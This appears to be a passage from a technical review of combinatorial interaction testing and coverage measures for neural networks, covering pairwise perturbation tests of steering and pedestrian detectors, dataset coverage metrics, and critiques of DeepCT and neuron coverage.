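The results cannot confirm the hypothesis that a few transformations are usually responsible for a failure, because a single test can apply several at once. For example, one photograph had 121 tests and 28 retained transformations. If two of the seven families kept all ten of their values, the other five families shared the remaining eight. If those eight were spread evenly and the tests used all levels about equally often, an average test would apply transformations from about five families. A failure in such a test could depend on two of those transformations or on all five.

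The team also used another criterion for altered photographs whose correct steering angle might have changed. It counted a test as inconsistent if the three networks' outputs differed by more than the limit. By this measure, 85% of all 2,046 tests were inconsistent at a limit of 0.1. But the networks sometimes disagreed on unaltered images too. On one original photograph, their outputs were about −0.62, −0.76 and −0.83, a spread of 0.21, which would count as inconsistent at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. The transformations therefore cannot account for all the disagreements.

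### The comparison with DeepTest

The same group (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) compared its tests with DeepTest's in a short follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They measured neuron coverage on Rambo and on part of Chauffeur. Because the pairwise lists usually contained many more images than DeepTest's, they drew five random subsets of each list, each the same size as the DeepTest set, and averaged the results.

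The subsets activated more neurons than DeepTest's images on 18 of the 19 photographs for Rambo. For Chauffeur they did so on all 19, although the difference was marginal on three. These results are weak evidence for the value of covering every pair, because a random subset of a covering array generally omits some pairs. The subsets may have activated more neurons simply because their images combined several transformations.

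The follow-up did not compare how many faults the two methods found. It is doubtful that activating more neurons exposes more faults, and the group had left that question to future work. It also left for later a comparison with random testing, which would show whether a covering array does better than the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the steering experiment on other networks. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes combinatorial methods that work on neurons, labels, or regions of a learned feature space. The closest later experiment with perturbed inputs is Wan and Wang's study of questions about pictures, which includes the comparison with random testing that the steering experiment lacked.

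Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change as four factors. A covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of values from different factors, needs at least 25 tests here because there are five types of image change and five types of text change. Wan and Wang built 64 of these arrays and tried them on the questions that a model got right in every single-perturbation test but wrong in at least one combined test.

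With 25 combined tests per question, the covering arrays exposed 51% to 57% of these vulnerable questions on average, depending on the model. Random selection exposed 40% to 46%. Running the strongest combinations first exposed 61% to 68%, and for every model it did better than the best of the 64 arrays.

Covering arrays therefore beat random selection, but simply preferring severe tests beat both. The outcome depends on how the tester defines a factor, so it is not decisive against low-order coverage. In Wan and Wang's arrays, a particular strength of blur with a particular strength of typing error is a four-way combination, so a pairwise array may not contain it. In the pedestrian example, each family is one factor with several levels, so a particular level of blur with a particular level of noise is a two-way combination, which every pairwise array contains.

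NIST has extended the interaction rule to self-driving cars. Its web page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations, on the grounds that nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer. The page's example is a fatal crash that NIST attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. This recommendation would not reduce the number of tests the pedestrian team has to run, because five-way coverage of five perturbation families at four levels each requires all 1,024 configurations.

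The page also quotes a 2023 study of automated driving systems by Klück and colleagues. Covering arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault on the study's list, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment. The arrays combined features of the driving environment, so the study supports using covering arrays to test whole driving systems more directly than it supports using them for image perturbations.

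### Networks do not have coded branches

The mechanism that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest does not apply to neural networks. As Tian and colleagues point out, programmers write a conventional program's logic as explicit branches, whereas a network's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data. A pedestrian detector has no line of code that runs only when darkness and rain are both high. Each perturbation changes the values the network computes, and the detector misses a person when the combined change is large enough.

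The number of factors behind a failure may then have little to do with how rare it is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five perturbation families has a severity level from 0 to 3, and the detector fails whenever the levels add up to 10 or more. Three families at their highest level add up to 9, so every failure involves at least four families. Yet 222 of the 1,024 configurations would fail, compared with four for a software fault that required one exact combination of levels in four families.

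The 16-test array from the previous section would catch this failure, because one of its tests has four families at their highest level and a total of 12. That test would succeed because it is severe, and the array's coverage of every pair would contribute little. A network's failures could therefore be easy to find even if it violated the interaction rule completely.

A network also fails on only some inputs under a given combination, whereas in the router example one test settles whether the combination causes a failure. Under high darkness and high rain, a detector may find 87% of pedestrians and miss the rest, depending on their clothing, size and position. The tester therefore has to run many images and decide how low the robustness score may fall before the configuration counts as a failure. The choice of limit can change how many families a failure seems to need. If darkness alone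 reduces the score to 0.90 and darkness with rain reduces it to 0.87, then darkness alone counts as a failure at a limit of 0.92, but at a limit of 0.88 the failure requires both.

Low-order coverage could still be a good way to test networks despite these objections. Two families of perturbations might account for most of the damage in practice, for reasons unrelated to branches. But testers would need to establish this from failures in networks, not from the software records.

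### Masking

*Masking* occurs when one factor makes a test fail and so hides the effects of the other factors in that test. Covering arrays are prone to masking because they put many combinations into each test. Arif and colleagues note that when a two-way array over three perturbations covers a pair, it leaves the third perturbation unconstrained, so a test that covers darkness with rain may also contain severe blur.

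In the 16-test array for the pedestrian example, every test except the clean image has four active families, for an average of 3.75 per test. Suppose that high darkness makes the detector fail whatever else is present. All four tests with high darkness then fail. Those tests also contain 24 of the 96 pairs that do not involve darkness. Each pair occurs only once in the array, so the tester learns nothing about those 24 pairs, even though the array nominally covers all 96.

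The problem is worse if any one family at its highest level is enough to cause a failure, because 13 of the 16 tests then fail. The three passing tests contain only 30 of the 90 pairs in which both families are at none, low or medium. The other 60 occur only in tests that would have failed anyway.

Robustness scores reduce masking but don't eliminate it. If darkness brings the score down to 0.10, adding rain can lower it by at most another 0.10, so an effect of rain that is large in ordinary light might not appear in the score. Testers can avoid the worst cases by first removing any perturbation level that causes failures on its own, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did, but some of the remaining pairs can still mask others.

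A factor can also make a test pass despite a fault. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a small program with five on/off inputs, a to e, and a faulty line that should run when c and d are both on. If a and b are both on, the program returns an answer before it reaches that line, and the test passes. Their six-test pairwise list has only one test with c and d both on, and that test exposes the fault only because input a happens to be off. Similarly, heavy blur applied to an image after noise may hide most of the harm that the noise would do by itself.

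### Finding the responsible combination

After a test fails, the tester may want to know which combination caused the failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a method of elimination in which the tester lists every combination in the failing tests, then crosses out any that also occurs in a passing test. The method assumes that a faulty combination causes a failure every time it appears.

The smallest arrays are poorly suited to identifying which pair caused a failure. If one test in the 16-test array fails, any of its ten pairs could be the cause, because none of them occurs in any other test. The tester can often rule out single levels, since each occurs in four tests, but cannot rule out any of the pairs.

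A direct remedy is to repeat the failing test with one family removed at a time. Suppose the detector fails with darkness, blur, fog and noise all set to high. The tester runs four more configurations, each omitting one family. If the score recovers only when fog is removed, the failure depends on fog, and a test of fog alone can show whether it is sufficient to cause the failure. If no single removal restores the score, two or more families may each cause the failure on their own, and the tester has to remove several at once.

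These follow-up tests are practical in the pedestrian example. Removing one family at a time from each of the 15 perturbed tests adds 60 configurations, for a total of 76. Testing every smaller combination of the families in those tests brings the total to 181, which includes all 15 single perturbations and all 90 configurations of order two. With 10,000 images per configuration, the 181 configurations require 1.81 million runs of the network, compared with 160,000 for the original array and about 10 million for all 1,024 configurations.

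Wan and Wang built this kind of check into their study. Every combined test has a matching clean test, a test with only the same image change and a test with only the same text change. When they re-ran the recorded failures of the two Qwen models, 84% and 86% of the combined tests failed again while all three matching tests succeeded. Both changes were necessary for these failures, which is good evidence that networks have two-factor failures. The study cannot show how common failures with three or more factors are, because no test contained more than two changes.

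Alternatively, the tester can choose the original list so that its results are enough to identify the cause. In a *locating array*, different sets of faulty combinations, up to a chosen number, always produce different patterns of passing and failing tests. A *detecting array* meets a stricter condition, that every harmless combination occurs in at least one test containing no faulty ones. That test passes, so the tester can rule out the harmless combination as a cause.

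In the pedestrian example, a detecting array that can identify one faulty pair needs at least 32 tests. If a pair occurred in only one test, and another pair made that test fail, the tester could not rule out the first pair as the cause. Every pair must therefore occur at least twice, which doubles the minimum of 16 tests needed for each pair to occur once.

The 64-test array for triples can identify up to three faulty pairs. Each pair occurs in four of the tests, and any other pair occurs in at most one of those four. Three faulty pairs can therefore make at most three of a harmless pair's four tests fail, so at least one passes and shows that the pair is harmless. This assumes that only faulty pairs cause failures and that every test containing a faulty pair fails.

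Some combinations of levels may be impossible or produce an image with no correct answer. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) extends locating arrays to systems that exclude some combinations, and includes an algorithm for building the arrays.

Locating and detecting arrays are used to determine whether particular combinations matter. *Coverage, Location, Detection, and Measurement* (2016) distinguishes these tasks from measuring the size of an effect, which is often what someone testing a network wants to know. A standard statistical model of the five families, with a separate effect for every level and every pair of levels, has 106 unknown quantities: one for the clean score, 15 for the single perturbations and 90 for the pairs. Estimating all of them takes at least 106 different configurations, so the 16-test and 64-test arrays are both too small.

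## Measuring which combinations a dataset contains

A covering array specifies which images to produce, but many teams already have thousands of images, perhaps from months of driving with a camera in whatever light and weather occurred. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues note in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that covering arrays are sometimes impractical, but that any existing set of tests covers some of the t-way combinations. A team can measure which combinations its images cover, then record or generate images for the rest.

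The same measurement works for training data. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes it as essential there because the training data determine how a network behaves.

### Coverage as a fraction

The combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is the number of different t-way combinations it contains, divided by the number that are possible:

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

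Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in at least one image, Uₜ is the set of all possible t-way combinations, and the bars mean the number of combinations in a set. Each combination counts once, no matter how many images it appears in.

Suppose a team has 10,000 images with yes/no labels for night, rain and motion blur.

| Night | Rain | Blur | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4,000 |
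| yes | no | no | 1,500 |
| no | yes | no | 1,000 |
| no | no | yes | 1,000 |
| yes | yes | no | 1,000 |
| yes | no | yes | 1,000 |
| no | yes | yes | 500 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Night appears in 35% of the images, and rain and blur in 25% each. The dataset contains all 12 two-way combinations of these conditions, so its two-way coverage is 100%. Its three-way coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%, because no image shows night, rain and blur together. If the conditions were independent, about 219 images would show all three. A gap like this could arise if the team's drivers slowed down on wet nights and so avoided blur.

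Real test sets often have much larger gaps. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker cite an analysis of tests that engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of two-way combinations, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations. Even a set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software did not contain every two-way combination.

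### Coverage of each pair of families

Overall two-way coverage can be high even when a dataset lacks most combinations of two particular families. Suppose the pedestrian team's camera amplifies its signal in the dark, which also amplifies the noise, so that the noise level in every recording equals the darkness level. If the recordings otherwise contain every mixture of the five families, they include all 16 combinations of levels for nine of the ten pairs of families, but only four for darkness and noise. Two-way coverage is then (9 × 16 + 4) / 160, or 92.5%.

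Kuhn and colleagues therefore calculate coverage separately for every group of t families and report three numbers:

- Sₜ is the overall coverage, here 0.925.
- μₜ is the coverage of the worst group, here 0.25 for darkness and noise.
- φₜ is the share of groups with full coverage, here 0.9.

The three measures satisfy Sₜ ≥ φₜ + (1 − φₜ)μₜ, because the fully covered groups contribute φₜ to the average and every other group has a coverage of at least μₜ. A related measure, *(p, t)-completeness*, is the share of groups whose coverage is at least p. In this example, (0.5, 2)-completeness is 90%, since only the pair of darkness and noise has a coverage below one half.

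The team then has to decide whether the 12 missing combinations matter. A faulty sensor could produce heavy noise in daylight, so that combination should stay in the count. If this camera can never produce a very dark image without noise, the team can remove that combination from Uₜ.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They used the laws of motion to identify encounters that were impossible or harmless, and removed about 60% of the combinations as a result. For example, two aircraft that are far apart in altitude and seconds from their closest approach would not have time to collide. Removing combinations can raise the coverage score without adding any data, so a reviewer needs to check the reasons for each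 removal as carefully as the score.

### How often each combination appears

Coverage treats a combination with one image the same as a combination with a thousand. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended the measure to include how often each combination occurs. The frequency of a combination c is

f(c) = n(c) / N

where n(c) is the number of images that contain c and N is the number of images in the dataset. In the table above, night with rain has a frequency of 0.10, and rain with blur has a frequency of 0.05.

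How often a combination appears in a dataset matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that many software faults are deterministic, so a test set needs to include the responsible combination only once. A network learns by adjusting its weights over many examples, so a single training image may have no noticeable effect on it. A single test image also gives a poor estimate of the robustness score for its combination.

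It is less clear how many images are enough, or whether every combination should be equally common. Lanus and colleagues ran a pilot study on one public dataset with several classical machine-learning algorithms, but no image networks. Making some combinations much more common than others sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard feature-importance rankings did not predict which would happen, and more data did not always remove the effect.

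DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets, requires 20 observations by default before it treats a region of the data as covered, and its documentation cites a recommended minimum of 20 to 50. It looks for images with too few neighbours in a numerical representation of the dataset, so it doesn't need weather labels. By default, it adjusts the neighbourhood size until 1% of the images count as uncovered, so a team can use the result to find its most unusual images but not to show that the dataset is complete.

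### Comparing two datasets

A dataset can have gaps that never matter because the missing combinations do not occur where the system operates. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets directly. If S is the training data and T is data from testing or deployment, the *set-difference coverage* is

SDCCₜ(T \ S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the t-way combinations that appear in T but not in S. A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination found in deployment, and a value of 1 means they contain none.

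Suppose the team trains a detector on the 10,000 images above and sells it to a delivery company whose vans drive fast on wet nights. If the company's recordings contain all eight three-way combinations, the difference from deployment to training is 1/8, or 12.5%, and the difference from training to deployment is 0. With t = 2, both differences are 0, so the comparison doesn't reveal the three-way combination missing from the training images.

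Frequencies allow a less strict comparison. For a threshold T that the user chooses, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker treat a combination as characteristic of one dataset if it is more than T times as common there as in the other. If T is 5 and rain with blur appears in 5% of the training images, it would be characteristic of the company's images if it appeared in more than 25% of them.

Lanus and Freeman's main example concerns aircraft in satellite images of California. A network trained on images from Southern California did worse on images from the north, but a network trained on the north did not do worse on the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images contained 98% of the two-way combinations found in the south, while the southern images contained only 88% of those found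 in the north. The difference in coverage correctly indicates which transfer would fail, but this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

### From a driving scene to a test set

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch used coverage both to design a test set and to check existing ones. They began with a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. They described it with ten factors, including the time of day, fog, rain, road condition and the contrast between the person and the background.

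These factors had 11,520 combinations. The team added a rule that a wet or icy road always reflects light, which removed 2,304 of them. The PICT program then produced 21 tests that covered all 321 remaining pairs of values. At least 20 tests were necessary, because the road has five possible conditions and the day has four periods. Each test is a written description, such as a cloudy day with a dry road and no fog, which the team can turn into a simulated image or give to drivers as conditions to record.

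The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT needed 15 more tests to cover the remaining pairs, for a total of 23. Random selection usually needed around 100 tests to cover every pair. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three.

Gladisch and colleagues also examined what happens when a team discovers a new factor after building its test set. Their model of roads and lanes had 1.8 trillion configurations, for which PICT produced 420 pairwise tests. They then added road friction at four levels. The team would need 63 new tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random. It therefore helps to vary conditions during recording even before anyone plans to measure them.

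### An audit of street photographs

The same team also measured two public collections of street images, Cityscapes and a larger dataset from Audi. Neither had detailed labels for conditions such as weather, so the team used the objects in each image as factors. Cityscapes assigns pixels to 34 classes, such as "bus", "tunnel" or "sky", and the team counted a class as present if it filled at least 50 pixels and absent otherwise. The training images covered 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairs of these values, and the validation images covered 82.9%. The Audi images, with 38 classes, covered 96.4% of their pairs.

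Three classes had the same value in every Cityscapes training image: the recording car, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. A class that never changes is missing two of its four combinations of values with every class that does. If the other 31 classes all varied, these three account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing combinations, so most of the gap has little to do with driving conditions. Filling some of it might require moving the camera so that the recording car is out of view.

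None of the 34 classes describes the lighting or the weather, so the coverage score would be the same if the cars had recorded only on sunny afternoons, as long as the same objects appeared. The audit shows that a team can check thousands of images in seconds, but not whether Cityscapes contains the conditions in which a pedestrian detector is likely to fail.

### Coverage and accuracy on rotated digits

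Coverage is useful for networks only if it is related to their errors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined this relationship in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees.

They described every image with four factors:

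- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do
- the average brightness of the pixels, in four bands
- the image's position on a map of visual similarity

To make the map, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. They reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. Each image had six two-way combinations, and it counted as covered if all six appeared among the upright digits.

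The table gives the results in per cent.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
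| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the rotated images contained fewer of the pairs found in the upright images, and Cody and colleagues present this as evidence that coverage and error are correlated. But a tester would normally look at the opposite difference, the combinations that appear in use but not in training. That figure was 7% at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, although accuracy was 95%, 27% and 20% respectively. The correlation also disappeared when the team left out the map of visual similarity, the only factor that changed much with rotation. Rotating the digits both moved them on the map and made them harder to read, so the correlation may reflect little more than the angle of rotation.

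The comparison between images at the same angle is more convincing. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of covered images and 18% of uncovered ones, and its accuracy was higher on covered images at every angle. A tester can therefore use coverage to pick out an unusually hard test set. Coverage would not work as a warning system in operation, because one of the four factors is the digit itself, which the network is supposed to identify.

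Cody and colleagues also tested whether better coverage makes better training data. They trained one network on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Of these test images, 1,337 were uncovered for the first network and 232 for the second. Overall accuracy was about 73% for the first network and 85% for the second. However, the newly covered images were so few that they can account for at most about three of the 12 points of improvement. The second network also had a third more training images, some of them at 30 degrees, one of the test angles.

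Adding uncovered images to the training data had mixed results. Retraining the original network only on uncovered images at a new angle did not improve it. Mixing them into a random sample worked less well than using random images alone, although taking images from the same regions of the map helped. But in an earlier experiment described in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025), a few images chosen by set difference improved a network more than the same number of random ones. Filling a gap with the rarest cases therefore may not help.

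### The reply to critics

Cody and colleagues wrote partly in response to Li, Ma and colleagues, who had argued in 2019 that measuring coverage by counting combinations of activity inside a neural network could mislead testers. Li's group said that natural images produce only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so a tester who tries to cover the rest will mostly create artificial inputs designed to fool the network. In their first experiments, coverage also did not correlate with the number of errors on natural images.

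Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage avoids the first problem, because it compares two sets of real images and ignores combinations that appear in neither. This is a good answer for measurements of data. They also claim that their results refute the second criticism, but those results come from a different measure, applied to the images and their labels, so Li's group may still be right about coverage inside the network.

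### Choosing the factors

A dataset can have complete coverage of factors that make no difference to the network. To find out which factors matter, Lanus, Lee and Freeman withheld one combination at a time from the training data, trained a network from scratch each time, and compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. They kept the training set size and network design the same throughout.

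They applied this to satellite images of aircraft. Landscape type and hour of day clearly affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft the network found), with p-values below 0.003. Image sharpness also seemed to affect both, and season seemed to affect recall, but with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. With five factors tested, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, so these two effects could be due to chance. The satellite's angle had no detectable effect.

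This method takes a lot of compute, since every withheld combination requires training a new network. It also works only for factors that somebody has thought of and recorded.

### Labels and levels

Every image needs a correct label for every factor. When a team creates synthetic images, it knows which perturbations it applied, but the original photograph may already contain some. For example, if software adds rain to a photograph taken at dusk, the label "no darkness" is wrong.

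For recorded images, people or software have to supply the labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a method that uses large general-purpose models to label images, including those in Cityscapes, and then searches for conditions in which a network does badly. The method includes a step to deal with the labelling models' mistakes.

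If a measure counts a combination as covered after one appearance, even rare labelling mistakes can make it wrong. In the example of 10,000 images, 1,000 show night and blur without rain. If labelling software mislabelled 1% of dry scenes as rainy, about ten of these images would be counted as showing all three conditions. Measured three-way coverage would rise from 87.5% to 100%, although the dataset would still contain no such image. Requiring at least 20 images per combination would prevent this error, but a less accurate labeller could still produce 20 false labels.

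The score also depends on which levels the team defines. Lanus and Freeman use a dataset of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) with labels for hair, live birth and habitat. If the possible habitats are ocean and woods, the animals cover 10 of 12 pairs, or 83%. The documentation for *CODEX*, Virginia Tech's software for measuring coverage, uses the same four animals but adds desert and arctic as possible habitats, which lowers coverage to 10 of 20 pairs, or 50%.

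Continuous quantities such as brightness have no natural levels, so the team has to choose where to divide them. In the recordings where noise always matches darkness, four levels per family give 25% coverage for that pair. If the team merges low, medium and high into one level, the same recordings cover two of four combinations, or 50%. Finer levels reveal more gaps but soon require more data than is available. Stefani and colleagues list four continuous variables for their collision-avoidance network, with 100, 32, 32 and 60 levels, or 6.1 million combinations. Their 1.97 million data points could cover at most a third of these. In an adjusted version, they gave the other aircraft's vertical speed one level instead of 32, which left 192,000 combinations.

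### Standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, the international standard on software test techniques, includes pairwise testing and measures its coverage as the percentage of possible pairs of values that the tests exercise. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates pairwise coverage of the conditions in which a neural network is meant to operate. Under this guidance, test data should also be representative, meaning that each condition is about as common in the data as the developer has specified for operation. The guidance sets no thresholds for either property. The paper proposes checking the frequency of each condition separately and then checking combinations. If the second check covers only pairs, the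 example dataset of 10,000 images could pass both checks without containing any image that combines night, rain and blur.

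## Covering combinations inside the network or a learned feature space

A coverage score based on darkness, rain, blur, fog and noise covers only the conditions someone thought to list. If headlights reflected in a wet road cause errors in the pedestrian detector and nobody listed reflections, the team can reach full coverage without testing them. The severity levels may also not match how much the network's internal activations change. Low and medium rain could have nearly the same effect on them, while high rain has a much larger one.

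Some researchers therefore take the factors from a neural network. One approach uses the internal units of the network under test, and another trains a second network to find the main ways the training images vary. Both then count t-way combinations as before.

### Neurons as factors

A neuron computes one number from the outputs of the previous layer. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed DeepCT, a method that treats the neurons of a layer as factors. DeepCT divides each neuron's output into two intervals, active above zero and inactive otherwise. This division suits the ReLU, a common type of neuron that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.

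DeepCT examines combinations of neurons within a layer because those neurons jointly determine what the next layer receives. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues compare this layer-by-layer inspection to a CT scan in *DeepCT*, the later published version.

Suppose one layer of the pedestrian detector has three neurons, A, B and C, and the team runs four images.

| Image | A | B | C | Pattern (1 = active) |
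|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1 0 1 |
| Dark | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 1 0 |
| Rainy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 1 1 |
| Dark and rainy | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 0 0 |

Two neurons have four possible patterns: both active, both inactive, or either one active alone. A and B show all four, and so do B and C. A and C show only two, because they are always active or inactive together. DeepCT has three criteria for t neurons at a time, which apply the previous section's dataset measures to neurons:

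- *Sparse coverage* corresponds to φₜ, the share of groups that show all their patterns. Here it is 2/3, or 67%, for pairs.
- *Dense coverage* corresponds to Sₜ, the overall share of patterns that appear. Here it is 10/12, or 83%.
- *(p, t)-completeness* has the same meaning as before. Here (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100% and (0.75, 2)-completeness is 67%.

For t = 3 there is only one group, and four of its eight patterns appear, so dense coverage is 50% and sparse coverage is 0.

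To complete the pair A and C, the team needs one image that activates only A and another that activates only C. It can set a rain level directly but not a neuron's output, so it has to search for suitable images, which may not exist. If C's output is always twice A's, the two neurons are always both active or both inactive, and sparse coverage can never exceed 67%. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) points out that DeepCT has no way to determine which patterns are possible. A tester who sees a score of 80% therefore cannot tell whether the tests are incomplete or have already reached the maximum.

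### How DeepCT generates images

DeepCT starts with a seed image that the network classifies correctly, then works through the layers in order. For each layer, it lists the patterns not yet covered and picks one at random. A standard linear-programming solver then searches for an image that produces this pattern while minimizing the largest change to any pixel. Linear programming works here because each neuron's output is a linear function of the pixels once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed. DeepCT removes every pattern that the new image covers from the list, and saves the image separately if the network misclassifies it. It continues until no patterns are left or time runs out.

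Ma and colleagues tried this on two small networks that recognise MNIST digits. They made 10,000 random variants of each of 1,000 digits, changing every pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one variant caused a misclassification for 266 of the digits. They excluded those digits, sampled 50 of the other 734, and ran DeepCT with t = 2 on those 50. The table gives averages per digit.

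| Hidden layers | Method | Images | Sparse coverage (%) | Dense coverage (%) | Misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random | 10,000 | 2.3 | 35.0 | 0 |
| 3 | DeepCT | 8,032 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | Random | 10,000 | 1.2 | 32.6 | 0 |
| 5 | DeepCT | 13,351 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 10.0 |

DeepCT found misclassified images for all 50 digits on both networks, so it can expose failures that random noise misses. Random testing found none because the team had already removed every digit on which it succeeded.

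Random noise was also a weak baseline. A single image produces one of the four patterns for every pair of neurons, which gives a dense coverage of 25%. Adding 9,999 noisy copies raised this only to about a third, probably because independent changes to hundreds of pixels largely cancel out when a neuron adds them up.

It is unclear whether covering pairs of neurons helped to find misclassified images. In the smaller network, the averages imply that about half of the 1,264 images made for the last hidden layer were misclassified, compared with 0.3% of those made for the first. Forcing an unusual pattern just before the output may be a good way to change the answer, whether or not the pattern covers pairs. Running the same solver on single neurons would have separated the two explanations, but Ma and colleagues did not do this. They suggest that their results extend the interaction rule to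 networks, but they tested only pairs, so they could not measure how many failures need larger combinations.

The method also loses the main advantage of covering arrays, which is needing few tests. If a tester could set neurons freely, ten images could cover every pair in a layer of 64 neurons, but DeepCT made 4,073 images per digit for the first such layer. The two networks had only 160 and 316 hidden neurons, and one layer of 1,000 neurons would have about two million two-way patterns. Ma and colleagues call the solver's ability to handle real networks "a big concern", and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* also warns of heavy computation.

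One way to reduce the number of patterns is to vary the strength, covering larger combinations for some groups of factors than for others. For example, a tester could cover every triple among the few neurons that most affect a particular neuron, and only pairs elsewhere. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), a comparison of testing techniques, describes a variable-strength approach that examines how the neurons of one layer jointly influence each neuron in the next.

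A perfect DeepCT score means only that the tests have put each group of neurons into every state. It does not show which weather conditions the tests included or whether the network's answers were right.

### Neuron coverage and errors

Neuron coverage is useful for finding faults only if test sets with higher coverage expose more errors. The evidence is mostly unfavourable, though most of it concerns simpler measures than DeepCT's, such as DeepTest's count of activated neurons.

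In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified a program that makes *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. The modified program favored changes that activated more neurons, and it was worse at fooling the network than the original.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier study by Yan and colleagues on four image datasets. They altered training images at random, kept the misclassified ones that raised coverage, and retrained the networks on growing collections of them. The networks did not become steadily more robust as coverage rose. They then retrained networks on misclassified images that did not raise coverage. These networks did not differ significantly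 from those trained on coverage-raising images on 11 measures of quality (p-values between 0.08 and 0.49). Attacks that use the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to increase the error, produced a higher share of misclassified images than coverage-guided methods.

These results weaken the case for neuron coverage as a target. They also make it harder to interpret the comparison between pairwise tests and DeepTest on driving images, which measured only neuron coverage. But they do not show whether DeepCT's combinations are useful, because Yang's group did not test them. Retraining is also an indirect test, since images can reveal a fault without being useful for correcting it.

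Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that existing measures correlate little with the quality of a test set, and propose a better one. They measure how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, individually and together, instead of dividing the outputs into intervals. The measure averages the absolute variances and covariances within each layer, then adds up these averages across layers.

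Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the replacement measure also has problems. Suppose two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Testing two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing reduces the score. Yuan's group avoids this by ignoring images that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the ±5 images come first and 100 if the ±10 images do. In Kim's experiments, changing the order reduced coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

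DeepCT's counts avoid these three faults, because a pattern stays covered once it has appeared and the number of patterns is finite. However, covering every pattern is of limited use as a stopping rule if many patterns are impossible.

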